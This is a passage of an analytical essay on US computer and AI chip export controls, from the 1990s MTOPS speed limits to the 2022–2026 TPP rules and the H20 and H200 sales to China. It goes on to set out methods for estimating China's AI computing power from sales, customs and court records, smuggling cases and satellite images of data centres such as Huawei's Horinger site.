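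After the new levels took effect, export licence applications fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in fiscal year 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. Meanwhile, exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 machines to 3,330, even though the later count used a higher minimum speed. GAO cautions that the change in controls may not explain all of this.

China bought 77 of the machines between January 1996 and September 1997, all without an individual licence. Their combined speed was about 239,000 MTOPS, an average of 3,100 each. That total was less than a tenth of Germany's and under 2% of the American total. A weapons laboratory needs only a handful of computers, though, and a national total doesn't show who received them. GAO did not examine how China used the 77. Checks after delivery would not have shown this either, because inspectors from US embassies could confirm that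 a computer was in the right building but could seldom tell what it was calculating. China had not agreed to such checks before June 1998.

One part of the missing assessment did arrive, two and a half years late. In June 1998 the Energy Department finished a study of how fast computers could help foreign nuclear programmes. As GAO summarises it, the benefit depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good data from past nuclear tests:

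- China stood to gain most, especially under a ban on testing.
- India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000–4,000 MTOPS after their tests of May 1998, which had given them data to work with.
- Russia would gain less, because it had so much testing experience already.
- A new nuclear state could probably build only simple weapons, for which a personal computer was adequate.

So the same computer could have quite different military value to different users, and its value to India rose in a single month even though the machine hadn't changed. This supports GAO's complaint that someone should have examined particular countries. It also weakens the case for controls, because all the speeds that mattered for India and Pakistan were at or below the lowest speed that Goodman and colleagues thought anyone could still control.

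### Were computers a choke point?

The Stanford authors told GAO that they had enough information for their theoretical approach. According to GAO's testimony to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, they had no figures for how many machines were installed at each speed, and they were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable". William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for exports, said that the authors also held company data they had promised to keep confidential. He may well be right, but that confidentiality left outsiders unable to check the central claim.

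Reinsch thought GAO had asked the wrong question about supply. The law defined foreign availability as a foreign source able to match American goods in quality and quantity. He said China needed four or five computers, maybe ten, and could get those without an industry to rival IBM's. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering second-hand machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. He also showed the senators a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself and was due to go on sale within about 18 months.

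This is good evidence of what a determined buyer could obtain, but weaker evidence on whether controls had to fail, because many of the computers available abroad were American ones whose export the United States had chosen to allow. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made the same point to GAO.

Reinsch readily admitted that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then what would harm national security, the reverse of the order GAO wanted. He saw little use in studying the harm from computers whose spread nobody could stop, since people could design nuclear weapons on an office PC.

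The Commerce Department claimed that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. Reinsch said that the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships in the American arsenal had all been built with computers below 1,000 MTOPS, and that every bomb in the nuclear stockpile had been developed with less computing power than many workstations now had. He said that skill in software, advanced manufacturing, experience and good test data mattered much more. GAO asked for the research behind the department's claim and received only the Stanford study. It also pointed out that the Defense Department officially listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare. Reinsch replied that an enabling technology is not the same as a choke point.

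Reinsch was right that a technology can improve many weapons without being necessary to build them. But the history of the American arsenal is weaker evidence than he made it sound, because the United States had tested its bombs by exploding them. A country that has stopped testing must rely more on simulation, which is why the Energy Department expected China to benefit. He himself made exceptions for precise weather forecasting, the flow of air and liquids, and the spread of particles from an explosion or a chemical weapon.

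The Commerce Department also had an interest in protecting exports, which Reinsch valued at more than $10 billion. He argued that revenue from these exports paid for research that the American military depended on, and that the Defense Department itself had proposed the 1996 levels.

The House Select Committee under Representative Christopher Cox was among those most alarmed by exports of high-performance computers to China. In 1999 it judged that China had been using such computers for nuclear weapons work. But it also held that China could realise the machines' full potential only with application software, weapons test data, reliable production and the ability to integrate whole systems.

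### The F-22 and the desktop

The F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, is a simple test of the method. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, as saying that engineers designed it with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. That was almost five times the limit under the 1992 rule. Under the 1996 tiers, even a military buyer in China would normally have needed no licence for the machine. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, six to thirteen times the Cray's speed.

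If speed had been the main obstacle to building such an aircraft, many governments would have been able to build one by then. A good 2004 desktop also nominally met the speeds listed for the first two rows of the table of applications and the low end of the range for nuclear blast simulation.

By 1995, the first premise no longer held for the F-22. The work was important, but it did not require a computer that anyone could still control. The entry of 4,000–6,000 MTOPS for a strike aircraft could mean that later designs required more calculation, or that engineers used faster machines because they had them. Only the first explanation would justify a control, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

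One difficulty is that MTOPS measures a rate, while a design job is a quantity of work. A calculation that takes a week at 5,000 MTOPS takes a little over five weeks at 958, assuming that the slower machine has enough memory and that the ratings reflect real speed. A fighter programme that lasts many years can accommodate such a delay, but a weather forecast has to be ready before the weather arrives, and a ship's defences have to respond to a missile within seconds. A speed limit therefore suited the group of military operations at 10,000 MTOPS better than weapons design.

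Delaying adversaries still has some value, even when a licensing level can't stop any of them from eventually getting a technology. Goodman and colleagues argued that the United States benefits when an adversary has to spend more money, effort and time to get it. Delay is a more modest aim than denial, and a licensing level can achieve it for a while.

### Why the numbers aged

Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters had to give the government ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, such as Russia or China, and officials had to visit every such computer after delivery. But the speed above which exporters needed a license soon began to rise. In July 1999 the government announced an increase from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3. GAO reported that the level for Tier 3 countries was 28,000 by August 2000, and it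 rose to 85,000 in January 2001. The notice requirement ended two months later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

In 2002 the level reached 190,000 MTOPS, higher than the starting figure for every military application in the table. It had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials reportedly made the last increase because of a new product. One of Intel's Itanium chips rated 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them rated 190,000. By this stage officials were setting the level by what manufacturers wanted to sell and no longer considered the upper bound. GAO complained to Congress in 2000 that the administration based its decisions on the availability of computing power and had not said which military applications it meant to protect.

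Goodman and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the computer market. A later government review, quoted by BIS, found that widely available computers had surpassed the 1995 control levels. Reinsch had already called the 1998 market the best empirical evidence for the study. This evidence answers GAO's doubts about the forecast fairly well, but not its doubts about the threat, because we can't tell what a particular army will do with computers from how widely they spread.

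Faster chips were one problem with the limits. Another was that an MTOPS rating covered a single machine, while users were learning to link many cheap ones. Users could also buy a computer below the limit and add processors later, in some models without switching it off. GAO found no proof that countries of concern had done this to evade the rules, but the Cox committee reported that Chinese users were clustering slower machines to get more speed. The 1998 Stanford study suggested rating each computer by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades. This would have accounted for added processors, but not for clusters of separate machines.

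Clustering was still harder than it sounds. Jeffrey Phillips of GAO told the senators that the slowest part of a linked system holds back the rest, so memory and communication between processors limit the gain from clustering. MTOPS measured neither, so it could overrate a poorly connected cluster and did not capture military uses that depend mainly on communication between computers, as Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995.

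In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended dropping MTOPS. The think tank went furthest, arguing that no single figure could adequately measure a system's performance. In his last weeks in office, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on high-performance computers altogether, but the law still required them. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect standard was better than none, and that officials could always raise the level.

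Governments continued to rate computers by speed but changed the unit in December 2005, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted "adjusted peak performance". This measure counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more and is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. Critics objected that it only replaced one measure of speed with another. It has lasted nonetheless, and in 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security was still revising a licence exception named after it. By then the United States had also begun to set performance limits for individual AI chips.

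## How do today's chip export rules turn a military worry into a number?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sales of the fastest AI chips to any buyer in China, and it planned to refuse most applications. The rules of the 1990s had let Chinese universities buy faster computers than Chinese arms factories could. The 2022 rules applied the same limits to both. Officials argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, had made the two hard to tell apart.

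### The military uses and the evidence for them

Officials gave their reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022): China was using advanced computing for weapons of mass destruction, for military modernisation and for surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) named more military uses when it revised the limits a year later. The evidence in the two rules varies a good deal from one use to another:

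| Use | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles | The blacklisting in 2015 of four organisations over supercomputers that officials believed served nuclear weapons work; the blacklisting in 2019 of five more for work on very fast computers and military ties; an intelligence forecast from 2021 that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile in a decade |
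| Military decisions, planning and logistics | Only the statement that China is using advanced computers this way |
| Electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming | The same general statement |
| Unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks | An intelligence assessment from 2023 that China was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis |
| Surveillance | The blacklisting in 2019 of police bodies in Xinjiang, for repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities |

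The evidence is most specific for nuclear weapons, but it concerns supercomputers more than AI. The stockpile forecast shows that China wants more warheads, but it doesn't show that a lack of chips is holding China back. For uses that depend on AI, the public case is mostly assertion. The bureau mentions information from intelligence agencies, so officials may have had better evidence than they could publish. GAO had complained of a similar lack of evidence for the 1996 levels.

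One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that some may, but replied that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. Both could be right, since a missile can carry an old processor even if its designers needed thousands of advanced chips. The Bureau did not specify how many advanced chips the designers needed.

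### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule rates each chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which counts as two operations. Manufacturers normally include this factor of two in the speeds they advertise, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits.

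The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the main limit of 4,800. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion (the rule excludes the doubling from sparsity), so its rating is 15,832. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the rating stays the same. If a chip's ratings differ between formats, the highest one counts.

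"Performance density" is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, excluding any parts with an older, flat transistor design. The bureau added it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, three chips that each have a TPP of 1,600 and 200 square millimetres of silicon would together match the 4,800 limit. Each chip is below that limit, but the rule still restricts it because its performance density is 8.

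The two measures together gave these rules for sales of data-centre chips to China:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with refusal as the normal answer |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with refusal as the normal answer |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to officials, who had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to officials, who had 25 days to object |
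| Any other combination | | None under these limits |

Military buyers could not use the notice procedure. For gaming cards and other chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres, only the 4,800 threshold applied. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300, and the company soon offered Chinese customers a slower version that scores about 4,700.

### How to design a chip just below a limit

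The 2022 rule had restricted a chip only if it had both a rating of at least 4,800 on a similar scale and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but didn't need a licence. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

In 2023 the bureau acknowledged that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It removed the condition on links and relied on TPP and density instead. (Oddly, it told one commenter that it had kept the condition, but the new definition of a restricted chip doesn't contain it.)

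Nvidia then designed the H20. The table compares it with the company's other chips, using the versions with the fastest links:

| Chip | TPP | Silicon (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Links (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

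The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400. At that rating, a chip also needs a density below 3.2, which takes at least 740 square millimetres of silicon. The H20 is as large as an H100 but has only 15% of its TPP. The density limit therefore forced Nvidia to waste silicon but did not prevent the design.

A gap also remains at the bottom of the scale. Density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600, so ten small chips rated 1,590 each would have a combined TPP equal to an H100's without needing a licence. In practice they would lose much of that speed passing data to one another, which is probably why the bureau tolerated the gap.

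### What the rating leaves out

The formula leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip must read all the active parameters from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so for a single user the H20 would write about a fifth faster, despite its much lower TPP.

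With many users, the H100 becomes faster than the H20, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. The H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. Beyond that, the H100 can produce almost seven times as many tokens per second. These figures leave out the memory that each conversation needs. TPP alone is therefore a roughly accurate measure of the H20's value for training or for a busy service, but not of its value to someone who needs a few quick answers.

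The number also leaves out the speed of the links between chips, which are as fast on the H20 as on the H100. In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory on its own, but not of memory already built into a chip such as the H20.

The rating is also a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for nuclear weapons work. Engineers usually simulate explosions and airflow with 64-bit numbers. The H100's ordinary circuits perform about 30 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 1,920. A chip of the same size that could do only these operations would have needed no licence under these limits. A separate rule covers exports for any Chinese supercomputer that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second in a limited space. The chip limits therefore mainly restrict AI computing, although the best public evidence of military use concerns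 weapons simulation.

A limit on each chip also does not restrict how many a buyer can have or who can use them remotely. The bureau knew in 2023 that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers for advice on possible rules.

### From worldwide quotas to sales in China

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit quantities too. Its "diffusion" rule left the United States and eighteen close allies largely free to buy chips, continued to bar China and Russia, and set quotas for most other countries. The quotas used TPP, the same unit used to rate single chips. The basic quota was a total of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

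The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Officials said it burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. Both complaints concern the quotas more than the unit of computing power in which they were set. The limits on sales to China stayed in force.

The H20 was already in dispute by then. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, strengths that TPP does not measure. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from those sales. The H20's TPP stayed at 2,368 throughout, so it cannot explain any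 of these decisions. Officials linked the July reversal to trade talks about Chinese rare-earth magnets, which suggests that the government used the licence partly as leverage in those talks.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which includes the H200. Exporters still needed a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but the limit for case-by-case review was more than four times that figure.

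In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that by mid-August the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Beijing was now stricter than Washington. The United States allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

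An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. The August deliveries were too small to change what a large Chinese developer could train, but the full allowances would be large enough, wherever the chips were located.

Case-by-case review depends on knowing the buyer, and the reviewers appear to have been in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In November *The New York Times* found that the department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office, to assemble H200 servers. The firm has ties to the blacklisted company Wise Road, according to a summary in Times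 of AI's *NYT* (2026). Such ties don't prove military use, but a careful review should have examined them. In 2022 the bureau had cited the difficulty of knowing the buyer as a reason for refusing nearly everyone.

### The bills in Congress

Senate Democrats criticised Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping when the two leaders met in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026), but stricter export law had support in both parties. In July lawmakers had moved to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chinese government protested against the US curbs (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

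Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the final obstacle on 3 December by giving his approval. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. It includes all three bills, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also stop sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, calls it the centrepiece of the package.
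- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, to catch smugglers.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the text would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The requirement would cover the foreign data centres that the bureau had worried about in 2023.

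A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, already well above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. For that chip, the ban would mainly prevent a president from lifting the restriction alone. The H200 is one generation older, and the 18-month ban would not stop its sale.

### What are the limits for?

The official purpose is to deny China's military certain uses. The bureau told commenters that it wanted to harm civilian trade as little as it could. But it also endorsed a speech by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who had rejected the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and wanted "as large a lead as possible". That is an argument for slowing China's whole AI sector. The limits suit this second purpose better, because officials chose them to catch chips that can train large models and applied them to every Chinese buyer.

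Supporters of denial can reply that the two purposes are the same in practice. If the military can use any model that a Chinese company trains, the only way to deny it the best models is to slow the companies. This argument depends on whether civilian models reach military users and whether those users need the best ones. If the People's Liberation Army (PLA) mostly needs small, specialised systems, it could run them on a few hundred chips, and a national limit would burden Chinese companies while hardly affecting the armed forces.

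A third group wants to sell chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 for selling China enough American chips, though not the best ones, to get its developers addicted to American technology. The sales would also take revenue from Chinese chipmakers. The bureau had admitted in 2023 that restrictions might create an opportunity for those chipmakers. But dependence gives the United States leverage only if it might cut off supplies, and a buyer that expects a cutoff has a strong reason to develop its own chips.

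Events in 2026 count against the case for selling chips to China. James writes that by August, Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, and Beijing was admitting H200s only case by case even though Washington was willing to license them. Sales can't make China dependent on American chips if Beijing won't let them in. Advocates of sales can answer that earlier American bans drove China to this policy, and the timing partly supports them.

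Each purpose requires different evidence. Denial works if PLA projects stall for lack of chips or have to use worse ones, and procurement records might show this. Slowing the sector works if Chinese models fall further behind American ones than they otherwise would have. That is harder to establish because better methods can hide the effect of a shortage. Even a wider gap would not show that the Chinese military had become weaker.

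A more direct test of whether to slow the sector or sell to it is whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If ByteDance buys 10,000 H200s and cancels orders for the same amount of Huawei computing power, China's total computing power does not grow and Huawei loses revenue, as advocates of sales hope. If it keeps the Huawei order too, the sale gives China more computing power. A developer that is short of chips will probably keep both. But Beijing's import licences complicate the test. If officials admit foreign chips only where domestic ones fall short, the H200s will replace very few Huawei chips, even if Chinese developers would much rather buy from Nvidia.

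## How is a rival country's computing power estimated?

Analysts would have to track China's total computing power over time to see whether American chips add to it or merely replace Chinese ones. China publishes too little for them to do this directly, so they estimate the total from sales figures, customs and court records, satellite images, electricity supply and company statements. The Federal Reserve (2026) used only verified systems for China in its chart of AI clusters by country and labelled the result a lower bound.

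### Sales and production

The simplest method is to divide a chip seller's revenue by the average price of its chips to estimate how many it sold. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its estimates for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing products and has disclosed shipments of recent chips. But the first buyer may be a cloud company or a server maker in a third country, so sales figures are of little help in determining where a chip ends up.

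Huawei's output is harder to count. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates it from how many silicon wafers the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can process and how many dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC. It forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, several times what Huawei's Ascend chips needed. This capacity gives only an upper limit on Huawei's output, because a finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China is short of.

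Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. They expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and this could fall to around 1% by 2028. In that year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a 99-fold gap in computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. These forecasts depend on how fast Chinese memory makers improve.

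### Customs and court records

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so analysts can trace most of the world's supply from there. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs study, puts China's share at about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, and counting chips alone would nearly double the estimate of China's share of computing power.

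Customs records can also point to smuggling when two countries report different figures for the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have less reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials than to hide the destination from Malaysian ones, since selling restricted chips is legal in China. Still, gaps like this often have innocent causes, such as different rules for goods in transit, and neither country's figures would include falsely labeled servers.

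Court cases give more detail, but about fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects allegations of chip diversion for 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press reports, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all be in China, and courts have yet to test most of these allegations.

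The larger uncertainty is the amount of undetected smuggling. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of cases, which could reflect more smuggling or more investigators. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at 10%.

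As a check, Epoch AI also estimated smuggling by multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

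Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000, and ChinaTalk's cumulative figure through 2025 is 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its method for the Chinese end from CNAS. A mistake about the number of sellers would therefore affect all three.

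### From megawatts to chips

Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that estimates cooling capacity from the type of unit and the number and size of its fans. For a Google site in Omaha with seven cooling towers of two fans each, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

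Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Small sites are easy to miss. As of December 2026, Epoch AI's directory of data centres covered only about 46% of the world's AI compute (90% range 30–79%), so adding up the sites in it does not give a national total.

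Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its electricity supply. They can look for substations, gas turbines and rows of backup generators, and in the United States they can often find the generators' capacity in an air-quality permit. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, and Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings. A site can also draw far more power than its generators' capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company publications.

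A site's power draw can be used to estimate how many chips it holds. If a site draws 100 megawatts, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 30% to what the computers use, the computers get 100 / 1.3, or 76.9 megawatts. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the network, the site holds about 55,000 chips. The 1.4-kilowatt figure suits an H100, which needs almost 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, before other equipment is counted.

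Each assumption could reasonably be different:

| Assumption | Values tried | Resulting number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 71 to 140 MW | 39,000 to 77,000 |
| Overhead | 40% to 20% | 51,000 to 60,000 |
| Power per installed chip | 2.1 to 1.2 kW | 37,000 to 64,000 |
| Share of racks in use | 76% to 100% | 42,000 to 55,000 |
| All four together | | 18,000 to 97,000 |

The share of racks in use matters only if the 100 megawatts is the most the site could draw, as estimated from its cooling equipment, rather than a measured load. The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. The four errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, and if they are unrelated, a realistic range is more like 30,000 to 80,000.

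The type of chip affects the estimate of total computing power even more than the estimate of the number of chips. Nvidia's B200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, so the site would hold only 37,000 of them, but each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, which makes the total 92,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 1.5 kilowatts and has 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the site would hold 51,000 of them, or 39,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts can rarely determine from satellite images which chips are inside.

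Estimates sometimes draw on companies' own statements, but companies may exaggerate to impress investors or keep quiet to avoid sanctions. Outsiders know of DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia through unnamed people familiar with the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The region has signed around $27 billion in AI computing projects, but a signed contract may take years to produce a working cluster, or may never produce one.

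### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which combined most of these methods. Cottier and Bye started with satellite images of three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings on Huawei's Horinger campus. They excluded the north zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers.

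They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes its picture. They concluded from these signs that three of the buildings were working by August. Epoch AI expected the fourth to start in December, partly because a local government had announced its completion in September.

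A data center with full cooling may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. This left about 170 megawatts for the three working buildings. To identify the chips inside, Cottier and Bye assumed that chips go into service four months after sale and matched each building's opening date with what Huawei was selling at the time. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

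Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the 90% range for Horinger corresponds to 3–12%. The occupancy rate is one of the weaker assumptions, since it describes the whole area and Huawei's own halls may be fuller. But even if every rack were full, the site would have only about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of Colossus 2. The conclusion that Horinger is far behind is therefore much more certain than the estimate of how many chips it has.

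To check that their estimate was plausible, Cottier and Bye compared the site with Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March, and Horinger would have used about 11% of them, which is believable for one of the company's main sites. But they had already used the same sales data to work out which chips to expect at Horinger, so the site isn't independent evidence that the sales data are right.

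Horinger matters for national estimates because it is probably one of China's largest AI sites. Of the other sites Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents when the fourth building opens and 141,000 in early 2028, when a new building should receive Huawei's next generation of chips.

### How much China has

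| Measure | Estimate | Range or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute located in China, since 2022 | About 10% | Includes chips that China makes |
| Share owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips |
| Huawei's output in 2026, relative to Nvidia's | Just under 4% | A forecast |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

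Smuggling can explain most of the gap between Epoch AI's estimates of China's share by location and by ownership. The group's report on smuggling implies that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal purchases and its own production. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, close to 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Uncertainty about smuggling alone gives this total a range of about 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

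ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and an estimate of the Western cloud computing that Chinese customers use, to get about 2.7 million. A companion ChinaTalk analysis started instead from the work that Chinese AI companies need chips to do and got 2.8 million. Its author admitted a good deal of guesswork and warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

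The official Chinese figure is lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 exaflops for June 2025, or 788 million trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is the peak speed of about 800,000 H100s. The difference may come from timing, smuggled chips or the definition of an AI chip. Outsiders would need a list of sites to find out.

### What a national total hides

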